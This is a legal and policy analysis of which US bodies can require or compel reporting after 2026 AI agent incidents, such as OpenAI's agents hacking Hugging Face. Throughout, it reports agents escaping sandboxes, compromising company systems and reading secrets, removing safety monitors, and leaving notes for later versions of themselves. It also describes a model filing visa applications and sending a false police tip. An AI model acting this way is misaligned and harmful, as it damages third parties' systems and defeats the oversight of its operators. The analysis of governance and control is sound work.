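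Even when CIRCIA is in force, a developer will not have to report an incident merely because its model caused it. The duty applies to a company that "experiences" an incident that actually jeopardises information or a computer system and has substantial effects, such as a serious loss of confidentiality or a major disruption to operations. If a developer's agents enter someone else's network, the natural reading is that the network's owner experienced the incident, not the developer. The rules for federal agencies work the same way. When OpenAI's agents reached websites belonging to the Departments of Commerce and Education, any duty to tell CISA fell on the departments, which may have known nothing until OpenAI contacted them.

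The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, requires listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to describe the incident publicly under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The US Attorney General can delay publication if it would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the SEC requirement will continue alongside CIRCIA.

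The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers unauthorised events carried out through a company's systems only if they jeopardise the company's own systems or the information on them. A listed developer whose agents launched an attack from its computers would therefore not have to file under Item 1.05 if the attack damaged only others, although it might have to tell investors about any resulting lawsuits in its other reports.

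An AI developer planning to sell shares must describe the main risks to the investment, including dangers it creates itself, in a registration statement called Form S-1. Anthropic filed one publicly on 26 October, and 93 of its 335 pages deal with risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story. Anthropic warns that an incident at any frontier developer could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business. It also acknowledges that models could gain access to third-party systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The filing cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomy can lead to, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

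An S-1 helps investors decide what a company's shares are worth, so it may leave out a dangerous incident that has little financial effect. A company with no plans to sell shares does not file one. A company that does file can face legal action if it describes a risk as hypothetical after the risk has materialised, because this can mislead investors. In 2024 the IT company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC accused it of doing this with cyber risks. Anthropic will also have to comply with Item 1.05 once its registration takes effect.

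Congress has passed no general law requiring businesses to notify people when their personal data is taken, though federal rules cover particular fields such as health records. Every state has such a law, which typically applies when someone acquires, without authorisation, names together with sensitive details such as Social Security or bank account numbers. The business that owns the data must tell the people affected, and a business that only stores it must tell the owner. Model weights, source code and test answers seldom contain such details, so an AI incident could be very serious without triggering any of these laws.

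The defence clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, is part of the Pentagon's procurement rules and appears in most of its contracts. Reports go to a unit of the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), according to the center's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*. Contractors with security clearances have further duties. The clause covers harm to the contractor's own systems, information and ability to perform the contract, so a contractor whose AI agent damaged a third party's network would not have to report it on that ground alone.

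### How the duties applied to the July intrusion

No federal agency appears to have said publicly which of these duties applied to either company. Neither owed CISA a report under CIRCIA in July, because the rule was not in force, and neither had to file under Item 1.05, because neither was listed. The conclusions below about the other duties, and about what CIRCIA would have required, are inferences from the rules and the published accounts.

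If CIRCIA had been in force and had covered a company of its size and type, Hugging Face would have had a strong reason to report, because the intruder ran code on its production servers and took private repositories. The company's security team ended the attack on 13 July, so the 72-hour deadline would have passed no later than 16 July, the day the company told the public. Breach-notification laws would have applied only if the stolen data included the kinds of personal detail they list, and the published accounts mention none. The defence clause would have applied only if Hugging Face had accepted it and the intruder had reached protected defence information, which no account suggests.

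Hugging Face's report to law enforcement was probably voluntary, since federal law does not generally require the victim of a crime to come forward.

OpenAI would not have had to report what its agents did to Hugging Face, even under CIRCIA. But the agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. They gained control of its internal package service, as its responders found on 5 July, and two weeks later they read secrets stored in its cloud systems. If a human intruder had done either, OpenAI would have had good reason to treat it as a substantial cyber incident.

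It is harder to say whether a company's own agent can be an intruder in its systems. CIRCIA covers events that occur "without lawful authority". An employee who misuses a password can cause a reportable incident, and an agent that exceeds its instructions looks similar. But OpenAI started these agents, set them a hacking task and switched off their safeguards, so they may not have acted without authority. If their conduct counted, and CIRCIA had been in force, a report on the package service would have been due around 8 July, three days before the date OpenAI gives for the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems. CISA might not have seen the danger in a report about one internal service, but it could have asked OpenAI for more information.

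The defence clause probably did not apply to OpenAI either. The company works for the Pentagon, but its $200 million award of June 2025 was an "other transaction" agreement, and the procurement rules do not automatically apply to those. Even if a contract had included the clause, it would have required a report only if the compromised research network held protected defence information or affected critical support.

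OpenAI said it had informed the authorities, but its statement did not mention a US agency. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the company also notified authorities in the European Union.

### The reporting rule that Trump revoked

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required reports from companies training models above the computing threshold that California later adopted. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had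 finished the rule.

The order did not require prompt notice of incidents, so it would probably not have produced a report on the Hugging Face intrusion in July. It would have given officials regular information about how well OpenAI's models could hack and how the company secured them.

### The ten voluntary practices

On 16 October 2026, the federal agency CISA, a National Security Agency centre, and CAISSI, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

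The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. An incident can qualify even if nobody is harmed and the agent stays within the developer's systems. The July intrusion plainly fits. The October case, in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor while copying code, probably fits too, though it may fall outside California's definition. A "near-miss" is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

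This definition avoids the main weakness of the general laws. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or information, whereas a control incident originates with the AI system, so the developer has something to report even when the victim doesn't. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives an example from Anthropic. A model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real State Department site. Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The event looks very much like a control incident, but it fits badly under a law on break-ins because the department said that nobody had compromised its systems.

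The definition excludes actions that an outsider caused, for example by hiding malicious instructions in text that an agent reads. The agencies treat such actions as instructed.

Much of the guidance covers what to do before and after an incident. Developers should limit communication between agents to intended channels, assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and prevent agents from accessing monitoring systems. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the evidence to preserve, including model weights and tamper-resistant logs that let investigators reconstruct each agent's actions. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting, developers should confirm that their improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

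The restart practice might have helped in July, when the agents were back on the internet within about a day of OpenAI resuming cybersecurity evaluations with a rebuilt package service. A replay alone might have missed the new route, but a broader test of the network limits, which the agencies also recommend, would have had a better chance of finding it.

Under the reporting practices, developers should first notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised or exploited, including systems that were only a step towards the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff. They should next meet any legal duty to report, and then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA centre about control incidents and near-misses. The agencies want these reports to explain why the agents acted as they did, because a conventional cyber report might describe only the damage.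 The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

A developer that ignores the practices breaks no law, but the National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. If courts agree, a company that kept no usable logs could find it harder to defend a lawsuit. However, that pressure would come only after someone sued, and it would do little about an incident that no outsider knew about.

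In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga argues that the guidance is written for developers and deployers and leaves out organisations that agents might attack, such as Hugging Face. He is right that such organisations need their own advice, for example on keeping logs that an outside agent cannot alter. But he overstates the problem when he says the document does not cover victims, since it includes an instruction for developers to notify them.

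His figures on delay are more troubling. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false homicide tip that its model sent to Philadelphia police, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A developer can't notify victims of an incident it hasn't detected, so the monitoring practices may matter more here than the reporting practices.

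### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls and oversight teams, and to hire outside auditors whose findings an independent committee would review. The commitments that Lau and colleagues list do not include reporting incidents to the government. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

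The administration soon used stronger language. Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, and five days later Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The Force responded that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the Axios report through Anadolu Agency, says Axios specified no sanctions or means of checking compliance. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

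A legal duty for private companies must come from a statute, a regulation under a statute, or a contract. A task force cannot create one by announcing it, and the published accounts of the statement cite no statute, regulation or contract. At its first formal meeting, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, said on 17 October that establishing how companies report was a central priority. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the Force was still considering mandatory reporting. The Force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

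Large developers may comply anyway. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, is a vice chair of the Force, and few companies would want to be caught hiding an incident from it. But a smaller developer, or one that classifies an event as minor, faces less pressure to report.

### The case for voluntary reporting, and the case against

Trump has promised that his administration "will not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the Force, argues in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that slowing development would not stop America's adversaries from advancing. He also says existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws offer ways to hold developers accountable. Clayton wants candid exchanges that keep the government informed of each development without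 holding companies back.

Kupor's point about adversaries is a reason to avoid slowing AI development, but it has little bearing on reporting, because a company can file a report without pausing a training run. Kupor himself says that developers must notify the government of problems and that officials will not simply take companies' word for their safety work. He and Clayton seem to want the information, and the disagreement is about whether a law should require it.

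A better argument for voluntary guidance is that agencies can issue it faster. The agencies published their ten practices within three months of OpenAI's admission in July, while CIRCIA still had no final rule more than four years after Congress passed it. The agencies also expect new technical solutions to change how developers apply the practices, and guidance is easier to revise than a regulation.

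The main argument against relying on companies to report voluntarily is how incidents came to light in 2026. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. It concludes that current regimes do not reliably get incidents reported or independently investigated. Voluntary reporting also lets each company choose its own criteria. In September, for example, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). As a result, a company that searches thoroughly for incidents and publishes them can appear less safe than one that doesn't search.

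Companies required to report might still write as little as the law allows. As Hoefer points out, a useful report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, and those details could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. CIRCIA addresses this problem by barring the use of a company's report as evidence in court, though investigators can still obtain the underlying facts in other ways.

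The Force may be moving towards a similar bargain. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from a software vendor's news page, says that the Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. If that is accurate, it matters what the limits cover. Protecting the report itself would encourage candour with little harm to victims, but protecting the conduct it describes could let a careless developer escape a penalty by reporting promptly.

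## Which US bodies can compel answers?

A voluntary report contains only what a company chooses to include. Officials who want engineers' messages, monitoring logs or sworn testimony need compulsory process, a demand that a court can enforce. Several US bodies have this power, but legislators mostly granted it for other purposes, such as protecting consumers or policing the sale of shares. Before using it to investigate an AI agent's escape, an investigator therefore has to connect the incident to one of those purposes.

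| Body | What it can demand | What happens if the company refuses | What it can order without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Documents and testimony | The attorney general asks a court to enforce the subpoena | Usually nothing |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, written answers and testimony | The FTC asks a federal court to enforce the demand | An end to an unlawful practice, after a hearing inside the agency |
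| Justice Department and FBI | Documents and testimony through a grand jury; searches with a warrant | A judge can hold the company in contempt | Nothing |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Documents and testimony | The SEC asks a federal court to enforce the subpoena | An end to a securities violation, or a halt to a share offering, after a hearing |
| Congress | Documents and testimony | A chamber can refer the refusal for prosecution or go to court | Nothing, unless it passes a law |

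### California's subpoena and lawsuit

A state attorney general enforces the state's consumer-protection laws and can usually demand evidence before suing anyone. California's Government Code lets the Attorney General subpoena documents and witnesses without first showing that the company did anything wrong. Courts check only that the law authorises the inquiry, the demand is clear enough and the material is reasonably relevant.

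A company can object that a demand is too broad or covers legally privileged material, and hand over only part of what the state demanded. The Attorney General must then ask a judge to order compliance, and the company risks contempt only if it defies that order. Before the judge rules, the company can negotiate for weeks at little legal risk.

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). His office was also examining Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The California Department of Justice announced that Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena the day before. *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* (Grande, 2026) dates that announcement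 to 1 October, which puts the subpoena on 30 September and explains why some accounts place it in September and others in October.

Bonta sued OpenAI 47 days after serving it with a subpoena. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that the company refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times.

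Both accounts could be true, because a company can give many briefings and still withhold the records an investigator would need to check them. Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, but a lawsuit gives the state broader powers. In discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence, the state can question OpenAI's engineers under oath and ask the judge to punish a failure to produce records. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence from the public.

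The complaint names OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business the foundation controls. Officials found no duty to report the intrusion under SB 53, but neither of the complaint's two claims depends on that law.

The first claim uses the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing to test despite signs that its safeguards were too weak. Unlike a private plaintiff, the Attorney General does not have to show that the practice caused a loss of money or property, which helps in a case where few people had measurable losses.

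The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it did not hide the danger, since the complaint also says the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But a company can be open about the risks of its models and still mislead people about its safeguards. The claim may depend on how specific OpenAI's assurances were and what its staff knew when the company made them.

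The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials stop conduct that unreasonably harms a community or a large number of people, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. California argues that the social value of unsafe testing doesn't justify the risk to companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users, according to IBTimes UK. The state also says OpenAI's agents disrupted local organisations and interfered with Californians' use of property, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

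Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. The California decision helps Bonta, but lead paint was already in thousands of homes, while much of the harm he describes has not happened. He will need to persuade a judge that repeated escapes are a present hazard to the public.

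The complaint's allegations remain unproven. Its most quoted figure is more than 80 losses of control, compared with 27 publicly reported. A loss of control can mean that an agent reached a website it should not have, so the figure is not a count of successful attacks. Bonta blurred this difference by calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

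In its September framework for disclosing such incidents, OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency even when unsure how significant an event was, Reuters reported. Two months later, more than 50 cases were still unpublished. They may be trivial or still under review, or OpenAI may have counted them differently for the state. Nobody outside the company can tell without the details, which Bonta's office says it has not received.

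OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. The state disagrees and points to an agent that broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. The complaint also cites the RubyGems code repository and the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, according to IBTimes UK.

The complaint and OpenAI's published account differ on how the company discovered its loss of control. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI writes in its technical report that its responders found the connection themselves on 20 July and then contacted Hugging Face. Either way, the company learned about a week after the intrusion ended that its agents were responsible, so the difference does little to weaken the state's argument about poor monitoring.

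The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which would hardly affect OpenAI. But California courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI's penalty could therefore depend more on how many people received its safety assurances than on how many agents escaped.

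Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but a company usually can't escape liability by showing that its competitors did the same thing. A better objection is that the suit may lead other developers to publish less, unless attorneys general also pursue companies that disclose nothing. The complaint relies partly on incidents and research that OpenAI itself published, including its disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring.

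California also has leverage over OpenAI through the binding agreement under which Bonta and other officials cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. The agreement includes security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, summarising a POLITICO report). If OpenAI broke the agreement, the state might be able to enforce it directly, without having to argue that consumer or nuisance law covers a sandbox. The agreement does not cover Anthropic or Google.

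### Other states

On 3 August, the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of 15 Republican attorneys general, asking the company to preserve 11 categories of material. These included everything about the intrusion, earlier break-ins by its agents, and notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves. The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to punish staff for protected whistleblowing.

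The request to preserve evidence had some legal effect even without court approval. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant records, and after receiving this letter OpenAI would struggle to claim that it didn't expect one. A judge could penalise it for destroying those records. The attorneys general also told OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, but this demand was not binding. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, though a company can start a similar test unless a court forbids it.

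The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) then went further than the coalition, announcing on 24 August that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for all potentially relevant documents and data to find out whether the company had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

OpenAI can argue that states other than California have no authority over how it runs its laboratory, because it is based in San Francisco and its staff and many of its records are there. If OpenAI refused to comply, Alabama might need help from a California court.

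Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the July intrusion. The suit seeks an injunction, damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and names chief executive Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight. Because the case is about ChatGPT's effects on its users, an order might change the public product without affecting how OpenAI tests unreleased models.

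Other state action has the same focus. In June, before the intrusion, a coalition of attorneys general was asking OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Eight states sued over ChatGPT's safety in October. California's November suit was the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

### The Federal Trade Commission

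The FTC enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices across most of the economy. Its usual tool in a consumer case is a civil investigative demand, which is much like a subpoena but can also require a company to write reports and answer questions. Written answers are useful after an AI incident because the logs may record what an agent did but not why the staff allowed a test to continue.

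A company that objects to an FTC demand must first discuss its objections with the agency's staff. It can then ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. If they refuse, the FTC must still ask a federal judge to enforce the demand before the company can be punished for ignoring it. Most companies negotiate instead, partly because a formal objection usually becomes public.

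The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology poses to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In October it sent compulsory demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. An industry-wide inquiry addresses OpenAI's objection to being singled out and lets the agency compare how different laboratories handle the same problem. But Myrow notes that FTC investigations can take years. The agency sent OpenAI an earlier demand in 2023 about possible harm to consumers and the security of their data, and no public enforcement case is known to have followed.

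It is uncertain whether Section 5 covers harm done during testing. Under the deception rule, the FTC would have to show that OpenAI made a misleading claim that mattered to reasonable consumers. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday probably did not choose it because of what OpenAI said about its sandbox. But a business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its systems may well have cared about the company's statements on controlling those agents, and the FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers in some cases.

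A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The victims need not be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi*, a 2010 case, a federal appeal court in California held a company responsible after fraudsters used its website to create cheques drawn on strangers' bank accounts. The company had set up a system that was easy to abuse and had failed to check who was using it.

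That case helps the FTC, but strangers lost money in it. At Hugging Face, the only customer data OpenAI's agents are known to have reached was five datasets linked to hacking tests. The FTC would probably have to rely on likely injury, arguing that agents with these skills will eventually hurt ordinary people if developers keep testing them in poorly isolated environments. OpenAI could respond that testing dangerous skills protects consumers. The FTC could accept that and still object to testing without adequate isolation, since testing in a better sandbox would keep most of the benefit.

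If the FTC proves a violation, it can order the company to stop. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, though it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks an order. Companies often settle and accept orders that last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. Settlements can also restrict the technology itself. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete algorithms it had built from users' photos, and in 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security.

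An FTC order on AI testing would need precise terms. In 2018 a federal appeal court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a reasonable security programme, because the FTC had not specified what the company had to do or stop doing. An instruction to "test models safely" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to specify, for example, that a test must stop when an agent reaches the internet without permission. It would need engineers who understand sandboxes well enough to write such terms.

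### The Justice Department and the FBI

Federal prosecutors can start by treating the July events as a break-in by one party's computers into another's, which is the most natural description. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Using login details that a stranger left exposed does not make the access lawful.

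Prosecutors also have the strongest tools for gathering evidence. A grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether to bring charges, can subpoena records and witnesses. With a judge's approval, the FBI can search a company's offices and seize its computers. A company can ask a judge to cancel an unreasonable subpoena, but courts presume that the grand jury is acting properly. An employee can refuse to give self-incriminating testimony, but a company must produce its records even if they incriminate it.

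Prosecution is difficult because every offence under the act that fits the intrusion requires someone to have intentionally accessed or damaged a computer. An AI model is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it. They can charge a company, but normally only based on what its employees did and intended. The word "agent" is misleading here because in law it means a person or organisation that acts for someone else, and no court has settled that software counts as one.

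Investigators would therefore look for an employee who wanted the models to enter outside systems. The published accounts describe no such employee, but they do describe staff who misjudged warnings in May and June, which may have been careless or even reckless. One part of the act punishes reckless damage, but only where the access itself was intentional, so recklessness about an insecure sandbox is not enough.

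Prosecutors have a few ways around this, but none is easy. The doctrine of wilful blindness treats a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. An email in which a manager told staff not to look into agents' internet use could support such a case. Even then, knowing that agents might get out falls short of intending them to break into Hugging Face. Prosecutors could also try to attribute the model's reasoning to the company, since at least one agent recorded that the attack was arguably unauthorised. If a court accepted this, the developer would be criminally responsible for a purpose that no human had.

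There is good reason to keep the intent requirement, because without it a researcher whose program strayed onto the wrong server could face prison. The Justice Department already tells prosecutors not to charge people who test computer security in good faith and try to avoid harm. OpenAI was also testing security, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and the agents had no instruction to avoid harming it. Congress could choose a middle course, as it did in the Clean Water Act, which makes some negligent discharges a crime. Prosecutors in those cases do not have to prove that anyone meant to pollute.

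The FBI received an alert about the intrusion in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a Reuters story. No prosecutor appears to have charged the company or any of its staff, but a criminal investigation could still be under way because grand jury proceedings are secret. The public may therefore never learn anything from a criminal inquiry, even if it collects the best evidence.

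Prosecutors cannot order a developer to change its practices, but they could negotiate changes in exchange for dropping or delaying charges, often with an outside monitor to check compliance. They would have little leverage without a credible criminal case.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC can investigate companies that are not listed on a stock exchange, because federal law bans fraud in any sale of securities, including private sales to investment funds. In 2018, for example, the SEC charged the private blood-testing company Theranos with misleading investors about its technology. OpenAI could face similar questions if it told investors that its testing was secure when its executives knew otherwise.

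After opening a formal investigation, SEC staff can subpoena documents and take sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the SEC must ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The SEC can order a company to stop violating securities law, but since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, it has had to go before a jury to win civil penalties for fraud.

An SEC investigation would concern what the company told investors, so an accurate warning is a good defence even if the company's conduct was dangerous. A developer that told investors its agents regularly escape could keep running the same tests and still satisfy the SEC. An executive who assured investors that a problem was fixed, when internal messages showed it was not, would face much greater legal risk. SEC staff could start by comparing each of the company's risk disclosures with what its engineers knew on the day the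 company made it.

The SEC has a quicker way to question a company that is offering shares. Its staff review the registration statement, send written comments and expect answers before the offering goes ahead. Anthropic filed its statement publicly in October, so the staff could ask how often its agents have left their sandboxes and whether the risk section describes this fairly. The company can decline to answer, but the SEC can then delay the offering or, after a hearing, block it. The SEC usually publishes these letters after its review, so the public might also learn from them.

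The SEC does not appear to have announced an investigation of any developer over the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's agents affected the websites of the SEC and other agencies, so the SEC could be a witness in another body's case as well as conduct its own investigation.

### Congress

Congress can investigate any subject on which it could pass a law, including AI safety. The Constitution does not mention this power, but the Supreme Court has recognised it since the 1920s as part of making laws. Committees do not have to suspect a crime or a misleading statement, so one that is considering a law on monitoring could ask about missed warnings at OpenAI. This makes their authority a better fit for an AI incident than any agency's.

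Most congressional inquiries begin with a letter from one or more members of Congress. A company can ignore the letter, though doing so may bring unwanted publicity. The next step is a committee subpoena. Many House committee chairs can issue one alone, while Senate committees more often require a vote or the agreement of the senior member from the other party. Witnesses who knowingly lie to a committee commit a crime.

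A company has fewer grounds for resisting Congress than for resisting an agency. Trade secrecy is no defence, and committees do not consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. Courts will not normally stop a committee from issuing a subpoena, so a company that considers one improper usually has to refuse to comply and defend itself if Congress tries to enforce it.

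Slow enforcement makes refusal attractive. A chamber of Congress can vote to refer a person for criminal contempt, which carries up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. An administration that opposed the inquiry could let the referral lapse. The Senate can also ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. In 2016 it did so against the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website, and won an order for documents on how the company screened advertisements for sex trafficking. The subpoena dated from the previous year, and AI models can change a great deal during such a delay.

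In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. A senator can compel answers only through a committee or subcommittee with subpoena power. The same month, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to Congress asking it to regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Department of Justice. A congressional inquiry could supply evidence for such a law even if it made no finding against OpenAI.

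The majority party chairs the committees, so a change of majority in January 2027 would move the subpoena power in the affected chamber to the other party. Members who could only write letters this year could then compel testimony from developers and demand records from the administration, including records of its dealings with the companies. House subpoenas expire with the old Congress, so new chairs must reissue them. Hawley can remain a chair only if his party keeps the Senate. Separate limits apply to what a committee can learn if the relevant records are classified.

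A new majority will find it easier to ask questions than to change the law. A bill must pass both chambers, then get either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote there. A committee cannot order a company to fix its sandbox, but hearings could still influence developers because executives have to explain themselves in public and under oath.

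### Who can stop a model?

None of these bodies can, on its own authority, quickly order a developer to stop training or testing a model. A state or federal agency would normally have to persuade a judge to grant an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A company that violates an injunction is in contempt of court, and a judge can impose fines that grow until it complies.

Bonta's suit seeks a court order directing OpenAI to stop violating the law and to make its testing and development safe, according to Reuters. Myrow suggests that such an order could also influence rival developers, though it would bind only OpenAI.

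California law gives the state an advantage if it wants an order before trial. A private company asking for one must usually show that it would suffer more without the order than its opponent would suffer under it. When a government sues under a law that expressly allows injunctions, as the Unfair Competition Law does, and shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. OpenAI would no doubt argue that it would suffer such harm if it had to stop its research for months while competitors continued theirs.

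The company could also argue that its voluntary changes since July have made an injunction unnecessary. The alleged escape on 20 September is important to the state's case because it came after OpenAI had announced its improvements. If the state proves it, a judge has a reason to doubt that voluntary measures are enough.

A judge would still have to decide what to order. A ban on testing AI models' hacking skills might be simple to enforce, but it could leave OpenAI knowing less about what its models can do. An order that allows testing only on computers with no route to the internet would be narrower and would address what went wrong in July. Judges are not experts in this, so the court might appoint an outside specialist to check compliance. The order would also need revising as the technology changed.

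Private groups have asked for a much broader remedy. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California's suit and want the companies to suspend further AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. Their task is harder than Bonta's because private plaintiffs usually have to show that the conduct harmed them in particular, and a judge would probably hesitate to halt an industry when a narrower order could address the proven harm.

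The federal government can restrict a model without first going to court if it treats the model as an export. In June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's models. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends particular goods, software or technology abroad. It can do this through a general regulation or by notifying a single company that one of its products needs a licence. Such a notice can take effect immediately.

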